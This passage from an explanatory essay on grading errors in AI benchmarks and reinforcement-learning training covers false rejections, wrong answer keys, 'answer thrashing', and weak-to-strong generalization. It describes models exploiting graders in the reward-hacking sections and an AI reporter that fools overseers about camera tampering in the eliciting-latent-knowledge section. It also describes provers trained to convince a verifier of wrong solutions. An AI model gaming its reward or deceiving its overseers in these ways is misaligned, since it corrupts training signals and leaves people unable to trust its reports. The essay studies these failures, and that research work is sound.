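| Same scaffold, corrected grading | 78% → 95% | 17 points |

Only the second step involves false rejections. In the first, the agent produced more answers that the old grading accepted, so the earlier failures reflect the combination of model and scaffold. Kapoor was unsure why the new scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code, helped so much. But the older Opus 4.1 did almost ten points worse with it than with the Princeton team's own scaffold.

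The second step came from regrading eight tasks by hand and removing one whose data had vanished from the internet. To allow for random variation, Kapoor's team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from the three results. If all three runs gave the same number, the range shrank to that number, and an answer that differed in a distant decimal place failed. Anthropic gives the example of 96.12, marked wrong because the key had 96.124991…. In other tasks, Opus 4.5 had used a correct method that the designers had not foreseen. These problems were much less apparent when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored around 20% and seldom got far enough to trigger them.

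The split between the two effects depends partly on the order of the steps. Some answers from the old scaffold may also have been correct, and regrading those first would have shifted a few points from one row to the other.

Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the original τ-bench airline tasks using step-by-step logs of what each agent saw and did, and judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in another eight the database or the grading was wrong. In the remaining nine, the answer key required something that the written policy forbids, such as cancelling a basic economy booking without a qualifying reason. Agents that followed the policy failed those nine tasks, so the airline tests have penalised agents for obeying rules as well as for stretching them.

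The average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when Kirgis and colleagues removed 25 tasks they judged faulty. They describe the original performance as "under-elicited by nearly 50%", meaning that the reported score was about half of what it should have been. The score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five. The two averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the removed tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues had begun their search with tasks that agents almost never passed. Removing the half of a test that nearly every model fails will roughly double the average, whether or not the tasks are faulty. The higher score is therefore more accurate only if they were right that the 25 tasks were faulty, and it doesn't show that the agents had solved them.

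That judgement looks sound in most cases. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24 as faulty. The two groups agreed on 41, including 20 that both flagged. GPT-5, which was given the policy, the answer key and the log of a failed run, flagged 35.

Some runs are recorded as failures without ever being graded. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that on a public leaderboard for the airline tasks, one general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't start the grading program. The leaderboard had graded only 51% of the agent's runs and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those runs by the benchmark's own rule, the agent's accuracy on the tasks studied rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with an agent built for the benchmark. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can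 pass by leaving the database unchanged, but in 23 of the ungraded runs, the agent had made exactly the booking changes the task required.

### Would the person who wrote the rule accept it?

These faults are easy to recognise because the designers would not defend them. This suggests testing the harder cases by showing the solution to the person who wrote the rule and asking whether they accept it.

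Kapoor's team in effect did this. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic brought them the disputed results, and after three days of checking they marked the answers to all eight tasks correct. The test would also settle a case reported by Anthropic, involving tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Some of these tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. Whoever wrote the instructions would presumably accept an agent that reached the score. They would presumably also accept working code that a coding test rejects because of a name the task never mentioned.

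In the airline case, whether the rule-writer would accept the solution depends on how much of it they see. Someone at Southwest would accept the upgrade, but would probably object if the customer then downgraded and got the money back. A manager might also allow the workaround as a favour to one grieving customer, but not want an agent to offer it to everyone who calls. To judge fairly, the rule-writer needs to see the whole practice, including what it costs when thousands of customers use it.

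Sierra owns the benchmark, so it is the closest thing to an author of the imaginary airline's rules. *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra's March 2026 announcement of a new version, reports that the company adopted corrections from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic. The corrections fix wrong expected actions and ambiguities. The announcement does not mention the upgrade.

The rule-writer is sometimes the wrong person to ask. An airline has a financial interest in the answer, and a customer who bought a ticket under published terms can reasonably insist on them, even if the airline regrets them. Under Mowshowitz's "Fix the rule," the author bears the consequences of careless drafting, which is a defensible way to divide the risk between a company and its customers. It is harder to defend for laws, whose many authors may have wanted different things. Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who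 asked whether people had any idea how many such loopholes American law contains and bet that they soon would.

The author's opinion also cannot settle questions of fact. If an answer key to a physics question gives an impossible value, it is wrong even if the question's writer defends it. An author who cannot follow a solution may reject it for the same reason Krenn first distrusted the strange optical design, so asking the author helps only if somebody can explain why the solution works.

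The author can't judge every output in a benchmark or a training run, so an automatic evaluator has to guess what the author would say. Mowshowitz asked four models about the airline case. Opus 4.5 found it a difficult decision but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline, Grok with the least confidence and Gemini with the most. If developers had used one of these models as the judge, the grade for the upgrade would have depended on which one they picked.

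## What happens when training penalises correct answers?

When an evaluator rejects a correct answer during training, the mistake changes the model, whereas on a benchmark it affects only a score, and somebody can regrade the answer later. The harm in training depends largely on what the evaluator rewards instead.

### One update with a wrong answer key

Suppose the area of a triangle is 24, but the answer key gives 48. The model answers the question eight times, with seven answers of 24 and one of 48. The checker goes by the key, so the rewards are seven zeros and a one. Their average is 0.125 and their standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331, which gives these advantages:

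advantage of the 48 = (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

advantage of each 24 = (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

The update makes the wrong answer more probable and all seven right ones less probable. It pushes the 48 seven times as strongly as each 24, because the formula gives rare successes large advantages. Normally this is useful, because if the key were right and the model nearly always wrong, the large advantage would help the model learn quickly from its one success.

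The imbalance reverses as the wrong answer becomes more common. When half of the answers are 48, each 48 gets an advantage of +1 and each 24 gets −1. When seven of the eight are 48, each 48 gets only +0.38, and the one remaining 24 gets −2.65.

If all eight answers are 24, every advantage is zero and the wrong key does no harm. (In practice, the formula's denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing zero by zero.) If the key gave 7,316, which no plausible slip would produce, training on the question would have no effect, however often it was repeated. A wrong key is dangerous mainly when the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer.

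Training can reinforce an answer that the model rarely gives. If the model answers 48 in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one 48. Training often repeats the same questions, and over 12 passes the chance rises to 62%. After the first 48, the model becomes more likely to give that answer again.

A wrong answer key causes two errors, because the checker rejects the correct answer, 24, and accepts the wrong one, 48. If the checker had rejected 24 without accepting 48, it would have rejected all eight answers, so training would not have made the model more likely to answer 48.

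### The model that kept writing 48

These numbers come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which Anthropic reproduces some of the model's reasoning about the area of a triangle during training. The model reached the equation −S/2 = −12 and solved it more than once to get S = 24, but it kept writing 48 as the answer. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrected itself, wrote 48 again, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its final answer was 48, directly below a line of working that gave 24.

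Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems where the label that determined the reward was wrong. Here, training had given a higher reward for 48. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so the model must have answered 48 at some point. Being off by a factor of two is an easy mistake when calculating the area of a triangle.

Anthropic's researchers also looked for the cause inside the model. They used an attribution graph, which shows which patterns of internal activity contributed to an output. The graph traced the answer "48" to a pattern they labelled "say 48", which was already active in the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. They also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Its description of the activity at one piece of the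 problem statement included "the standard answer is 48".

Both results suggest that the model had memorised the answer, but they concern a single transcript, and an oracle's description can be wrong. They also don't show where the memory came from. If the problem circulates with a wrong solution, 48 may have appeared in the model's earlier training text, and the faulty label may have come from the same source. The reward would then have strengthened an existing memory.

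During training, the model learned to give a wrong answer to one question, but it could still do the algebra needed to solve it. This was presumably because training rewarded correct algebra on thousands of other questions.

Thrashing is rare. In the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that it occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to the later model, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. According to the Opus 4.6 card, a pattern associated with panic and anxiety was active in 0.5% of training episodes, but that pattern also appeared in many long stretches of reasoning with no visible distress.

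The later card also revises the explanation. Anthropic found the model thrashing over variable names in code, repeatedly writing a different name from the one it intended. The company concluded that any memorised sequence can cause the behaviour, so a wrong label is only one possible cause. The model usually recovers and completes its task, but it occasionally gives up and returns something like an empty list.

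Later cards track related behaviours, but their figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports how often the model committed to an answer and then reversed itself at least ten times in a training episode. The rate never exceeded 4%, while for Opus 4.8 it had exceeded 10% early in training. Many of these reversals may reflect reasonable doubt. In one example, a probability question had two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5, and the model changed its mind 30 times. It argued for 2/5 partly because that reading used more of the problem's setup. This is a clue to what the question's author wanted, but has little to do with probability. Training on a question with two defensible answers, only one of which is accepted, rewards this sort of guessing.

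Frustrated outbursts peaked at 0.2% of training transcripts for Opus 5 and 0.4% for Mythos 5. Anthropic writes in the Mythos 5 card that it is still uncertain about the root cause, so these rates cannot be used to measure faulty grading. During the training of Mythos Preview, however, signs of distress sometimes helped Anthropic find badly framed tasks, which it then fixed.

### How often training checkers reject right answers

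*TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) measured false rejections in a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems made for training. The researchers had a small open model answer each problem four times and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then compared these answers with the key, and the researchers counted a false rejection only if both models judged the answer correct. Both did so for 87,000 answers, or 38.5% of the rejections. The researchers read 200 of those answers and disagreed with the models about only one.

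The 38% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave four answers to each of 250,000 problems, or about a million in total, so the checker probably rejected about a tenth of the correct ones. Because the count relies on comparison with the key, it mostly leaves out answers that were right when the key was wrong.

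A rate of about a tenth is consistent with other work. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of grading errors in training, report that Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-based checkers reject correct answers. In mathematics, the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. At least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, so almost all of their errors were rejections of correct answers. In general science, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

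In the mathematics collection, correct answers were most often rejected because the key or the model's answer contained words. Formatting was the next most common cause, followed by notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. Science answers probably contain more words and units, which may explain the lower recall for science.

Checkers also reject correct answers for more trivial reasons. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and submitted them to four checkers. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. In the default setup of one popular program, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough. Another setup of the same program gave a different verdict on half of the answers. These results show that the number of correct answers lost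 in training can depend on a setting that few papers report, but they don't measure that number, because models don't produce these variants in the same proportions as Xin's test.

False rejections also waste training questions. Xu and colleagues followed two models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) as they trained on 5,000 hard problems, giving eight answers to each problem at a time. On average, about 20% of the answers were correct but rejected by the checker. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight answers to about half of the questions, but by the language models' grading, only 35% of the questions had no correct answer. On the other 15% or so, the model had solved the problem at least once and learned nothing from it. These hard questions are often the most useful for training, because the model seldom gets them right.

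Such losses are larger when false rejections come in clusters. Suppose a checker rejects half of all correct answers, and a group contains four correct answers. The checker would reject all four in one such group in 16 if it rejected answers at random, but in half of such groups if the outcome depended entirely on how the reference answer is written. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study of groups of eight found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within a group, although some of that may reflect question difficulty.

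### How much signal an unreliable evaluator leaves

A simple quantity combines both kinds of error:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a right answer earns 1 − FR on average and a wrong answer earns FA. J is the difference between the two. Group-relative training responds only to differences within a group, so J measures how much of the useful signal survives. (The division by the standard deviation changes the size of the updates further.)

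Gupta and Joshi collect error rates from several studies, which give these values of J:

| Evaluator | False acceptance | False rejection | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AI judge, same mathematics benchmark | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, deliberately corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The reward model in the last row rejects far more correct answers than the AI judge does, but it leaves slightly more signal because it accepts so few wrong ones.

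In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues predict that the sign of J determines whether training helps or harms the model. If J is above zero, right answers earn higher rewards than wrong ones on average, and the model learns at a speed proportional to J. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness and the model drifts. This happens, for example, when an evaluator accepts 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, since 1 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 0. If J is below zero, wrong answers earn higher rewards on average and training drives the model towards them. Their experiments with programming tasks agreed with these predictions.

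Models can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Although J was only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when it was trained with correct rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

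In the theory's simplest version, a noisy evaluator delays learning but doesn't lower the model's final performance. Real training runs have a limited budget, so training may end before the model catches up. Many runs also include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, which can also lower final performance. In a study with both features, random evaluation errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

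Even when the average J is high, training can also favour wrong answers on individual questions. On the triangle question, the checker rejects every 24 and accepts every 48. If the model gives no other answers, both error rates are 100% and J is −1. If 5% of the questions were like this and the checker were perfect on the others, the average J would still be 0.9. The model's general ability would improve, but its memory for those questions could get worse, which would be consistent with a model computing 24 correctly and then writing 48.

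### Errors that follow a pattern

The J calculation assumes that errors are random, so a correct answer is equally likely to be rejected whatever it looks like. But many errors are systematic and depend on some property of the answer, such as its language or format. A model can learn to avoid systematic errors, unlike random ones.

Egashira and colleagues (2026) tested this difference by adding errors to the grading of arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that random false rejections mostly delayed learning, though one model ended at a lower level when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. When the checker rejected correct answers across a whole domain, the model's progress plateaued, which makes sense because no answer in that domain could earn a reward.

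In another test, the checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. If seven of eight correct answers are in English and one is in Chinese, the worked update gives the Chinese answer an advantage of +2.65 and each English answer −0.38. These are the same numbers as for the triangle, but here all eight answers are right. The model can keep improving at arithmetic while its answers become useless to someone who reads only English. Human preference data can similarly favour one style among equally good answers.

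Many such adaptations are harmless. In one of the surveyed studies, models learned to add the marker for a boxed final answer, which the checker Math-Verify looked for. However, a benchmark that uses the same checker would count this as progress, so part of a model's apparent gain in mathematics may come from better formatting.

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong answer keys by replacing correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given, as in the triangle example. The model is therefore likely to give these answers again and be rewarded for them.

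Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it dropped by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. When given several attempts per question, the trained model was also less likely than the untrained one to get at least one right.

When every training label is wrong, J should be negative and the model should collapse, so a loss of 9.8 points is small. Practice at writing answers in the expected format may have offset some of the damage. Zhu and Kang also found that reliably wrong answers are hard to collect. In one set of labels built from a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% were actually correct, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. An experiment that used those labels as pure noise would have accidentally rewarded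 some correct answers.

Statistical corrections did not solve the problem. One method adjusts the training updates using an estimate of the false rejection rate, and it works well when errors depend only on whether an answer is right. It failed on labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the labels.

### What repairing the rejections gained

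False rejections by a rigid checker are easier to repair than wrong answer keys. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck each answer that the rule-based checker had rejected. TinyV did not review accepted answers, which helped keep the extra training time to 6%. They then trained each of two models on 5,000 questions, once with the original checker alone and once with TinyV added. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on four tests after each type of training.

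| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 → 68.7 | 62.7 → 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 → 73.4 | 79.8 → 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 → 43.4 | 48.2 → 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 → 32.4 | 38.0 → 37.0 |

Across all four tests, the average gain was 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a test Xu and colleagues had assembled from questions with hard-to-check answers. Without it, the average gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training also used questions on which the original checker had rejected correct answers, so training on a typical set of questions would probably produce smaller gains.

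The grading may have hidden some of TinyV's benefit. An AI judge graded HardVerify-Math, but the original rule-based checker graded the other three tests. A model trained with that checker went through the questions 12 times and could learn which forms of answer the checker accepts. Training with TinyV put less pressure on a model to use those forms, so it could lose points for correct answers on those three tests. The experiment therefore can't separate differences in mathematical ability from differences in how the models write their answers.

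Developers can also avoid false rejections by training only on questions whose answers are easy to check, such as plain numbers. Xu and colleagues tried this with a different set of 5,000 questions. On HardVerify-Math, the resulting models scored 53.0% and 55.8%, worse than the models trained on hard-to-grade questions with the flawed checker. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, but leaving out hard-to-grade questions apparently also hurts performance.

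Other repairs have had similarly modest effects. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker far more accurate than Math-Verify improved the trained model by only 0.8 points, and that combining rules with a language model added 2.3 points but increased training time by about a quarter. They also note that TinyV's false acceptance rate is unknown. A second check applied only to rejected answers can only change rejections to acceptances, so any errors it adds are false acceptances.

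### Why false acceptances usually do more damage

A false rejection withholds a reward from a correct answer, while a false acceptance rewards a wrong answer, which training can then amplify. False acceptances seem somewhat worse even when both kinds of error are random. Rad and colleagues compared them at the same value of J, 0.3. On programming tasks, models scored 16.0 when most grading errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 when grading was error-free.

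False acceptances can greatly reduce accuracy when a model can trigger them at will. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct grading, because writing the word is easier than doing arithmetic. When the checker instead accepted answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because it offered too little advantage over solving the problem.

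The same thing happens without researchers planting the error. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with an AI judge that tended to accept stock openings. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The survey contains no comparable collapse from false rejections alone. But false acceptances may do little harm if the model can't exploit them. In one programming study, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on separate problems hardly changed.

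This difference has led some researchers to trust rejections and distrust acceptances. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models only on rejected answers, making those answers less probable without directly reinforcing accepted ones. Before training, they used a few public tests to grade programs written by the model Qwen3-4B. Every rejection was correct, but between 21% and 65% of the accepted programs were wrong, depending on the benchmark. With 16 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved an average of 52.9% of problems across five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% after ordinary group-relative training.

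Every rejection was sound under the method's assumption that the tests check only what any correct program must do. That assumption is false for tests like the one in SWE-bench Verified that required the unmentioned name `get_annotation`. With such tests, training only on rejections would repeatedly push the model away from working code. When an AI judge graded mathematics, about 4% of its rejections were mistaken, and that share would tend to rise with a stronger model.

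Penalising every rejected answer also removes a safeguard of group-relative training, which makes no update when every answer in a group fails. Xu, He and colleagues restored it by giving such groups a weight of zero. Otherwise, a wrong answer key could push the model away from 24 even if all eight answers were 24, and nothing would determine which answer became more probable instead.

Strict checkers are therefore a reasonable choice when the alternative is a judge that a model can fool. The lost signal matters relatively little in mathematics, where rules accept about nine in ten correct answers, but much more in general science, where they reject about half.

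Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results depend on a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge.

The reliance on Qwen is a particular problem because some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. Such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The test problems may have been in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, a small loss from faulty rewards on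 the same benchmark is weak evidence that faulty rewards are harmless.

Gupta and Joshi also found no studies of how grading errors affect training on long tasks where a model uses software tools. A false rejection in mathematics often penalises a notation, which the model can easily replace, but in a task like the airline conversations or the repair of a large program, it could penalise an entire approach.

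## Does rewarding only recognisable answers make systems clearer but worse?

A developer can repair a checker that fails to recognise P/(3√6), but an evaluator who believes something false is harder to correct. When acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, an answer's expected reward is the probability that the evaluator accepts it, so whether the answer is true matters only if it affects the evaluator's judgement. If an evaluator with an outdated textbook accepts "this treatment is safe" 95% of the time and "this treatment is harmful" 5% of the time, the model's expected reward is 19 times as high for the first answer, however strong its evidence for the second. The policy with the highest expected reward gives the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept, which is true only where the evaluator is right.

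### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) was the first paper to state this worry in full. Its example is an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery while people watch the diamond through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then searches for sequences whose forecast video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and in some a thief might leave a fake diamond or tamper with the camera, yet the forecast video would still look perfect.

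The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, because otherwise it could not predict that the video will show a diamond that is no longer there. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train the reporter only on situations simple enough for people to know the answer.

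Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the vault into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the forecast video. In simple situations the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers. When tampering fools the person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

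Mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 training questions and get 10 of them wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, but a perfect direct translator matches only 990, so training penalises the translator for 10 correct answers. Christiano and colleagues write that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

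Their story is about a false acceptance, but a human simulator would cause false rejections too. If the AI moved the diamond to a safer room, the camera would show an empty pedestal. The human simulator would report a theft, and people would reject a good plan.

Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training strategy could fail, and they consider it unclear whether training would produce a human simulator or the other reporter. They later ran a contest for solutions. One proposal, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of situations with identical forecast videos, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could favour reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers might also differ because of some detail unrelated to the diamond.

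### Do models copy their supervisors' mistakes?

Image recognition provides some early evidence that rewarding only recognisable answers makes systems clearer but worse. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the 1,428 ImageNet test pictures for which reviewers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first when scored by the original, wrong labels and 29th by the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

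The models had not trained on these test pictures, so they could not have memorised the wrong labels. The training pictures probably contained similar mistakes, and the larger models may have learned their pattern more thoroughly. Or developers may have chosen the larger models' designs for their scores on the faulty labels. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open.

The comparison itself produces part of the reversal. A model gives one label per picture, so a model that matches a wrong label can't also match the right one. The search for errors also relied on ResNet-50, which is from the same family as ResNet-18. A picture entered the set only if reviewers preferred ResNet-50's label to the original, which gave an advantage to models that resemble ResNet-50. The reversal appeared only on these pictures, about 3% of the test, and correcting their labels left the overall ranking of the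 models largely unchanged.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested copying more directly. At OpenAI, they trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap that the large "student" recovers:

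share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

On 22 sets of language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but more than 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10%. Reward models perform this task, so this result matters most for the worry about training on human verdicts.

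The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, a student that is always right agrees with it on exactly 60%. If they agree on 75%, the student must share the supervisor's mistake on at least 15% of the questions. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, apparently because it had started to learn the supervisor's errors.

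One remedy was to add a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse when the student was not much larger than its supervisor, and it did not help on every task. The method also relies on a confident student usually being right, which is reasonable to expect of GPT-4 on questions about sentiment but not of every model on every subject.

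Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, the opposite of the pattern in the image models. The amount of labelled data may explain the difference. The language models had already learned much from other text and then saw relatively few labels, while the image models learned from more than a million labelled pictures. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training should end in perfect imitation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mostly theoretical follow-up, includes a similar warning against training a strong model so long that it fits the weak labels too closely. It also includes a proof that, for tasks with numerical outputs and under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree, so a student that agrees completely has no guaranteed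 advantage.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human supervision of very capable models might go worse than supervision did in these experiments. The text that language models learn from is full of human opinions, so a model may find it easier to predict a human evaluator than a small language model. That text also contains human-level answers to tasks like these. A student model could use those answers to overcome a bad label, but they wouldn't help it with a discovery that nobody has written down.

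### How a slight preference for the familiar grows

Even if evaluators make no mistakes, a slight preference for familiar answers is enough for training to narrow the range of answers a model gives. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) derived how large this effect could become.

Suppose people's rating of an answer *y* is

r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y).

Here q(y) is the answer's true quality, p(y) is the probability that the model gave to the answer before this training, and α measures how much the raters favour what is typical. Training usually seeks a high average rating minus the penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, and β sets the strength of that penalty. A standard result gives the best possible solution:

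new p(y) is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting the rating into this formula turns the term α log p(y) into an extra factor of p(y) to the power α/β, so

new p(y) is proportional to p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β).

For two equally good answers, the last factor cancels out. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Two answers that the original model gave 60% and 40% of the time have odds of 1.5 to 1. Raising 1.5 to the power 6.7 gives about 15, so the new probabilities are about 94% and 6%. If raters had no preference for familiar answers, the probabilities would have stayed at 60% and 40%.

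The raters' bias in this example is easy to miss because, by the usual formula for converting ratings into choices, they would pick the more familiar answer only about 56% of the time. Training amplifies this small preference because the penalty for changing the model is weak. With a stronger penalty, a β of 1, the two answers' probabilities would move only to about 65% and 35%.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. People tended to rate an answer as more helpful if it was more probable under Llama 3.1 405B, a model without preference training. The estimated α was 0.57, with a standard error of 0.07. Using a different model, it was 0.65. Part of this preference may be justified, since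 equally correct answers can differ in how easy they are to read.

The estimate of α does not fit the worked example exactly. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), but its derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. These are equal only for one-token answers. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the exponent would be about 1.06, which would change a split of 60% and 40% to 61% and 39%.

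Long answers can still shift a great deal, because they usually differ in probability by far more than 60 to 40. In the HelpSteer pairs, a difference of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 1.42. With β at 0.1, the formula raises that factor to the tenth power, so training would multiply the more familiar answer's probability relative to the other's by about 33. This figure assumes perfect training, and real training stops well short of that.

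Chatbots repeat themselves as the theory predicts. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same one, about coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. When the researchers asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the model gave five different ones. Human judges rated pairs of jokes for variety on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for ordinary requests and 3.01 for requests that asked for several jokes with probabilities. The model could evidently still produce the other jokes, but seldom did so in response to ordinary requests.

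*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that simply asking a model for many answers worked about as well or better, so the probabilities may not be what helps. Not every kind of training narrows a model's range. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), training on example answers can leave a model either too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Preference training is the kind that has been linked to lost variety. Collecting more ratings would not solve the problem, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their preference for conventional answers.

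### What checkable solutions cost

Evaluators cannot always check a familiar answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured what is lost when models are trained to write legible solutions, which an evaluator can follow and check for correctness.

For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained versions of the model.

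The researchers then added a verifier, a model trained with roughly a thousandth of the computing power, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model, called the prover, earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that old tricks were less likely to work again.

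The reward that worked best penalises some correct solutions by design. The prover writes several solutions to a problem, and the verifier, a weaker model, scores how convincing each one is. Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1, even if it is correct. Suppose the helpful prover writes four correct solutions and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the rewards are +1.5, +0.5, −1 and −1, and training discourages the last two solutions even though they are correct.

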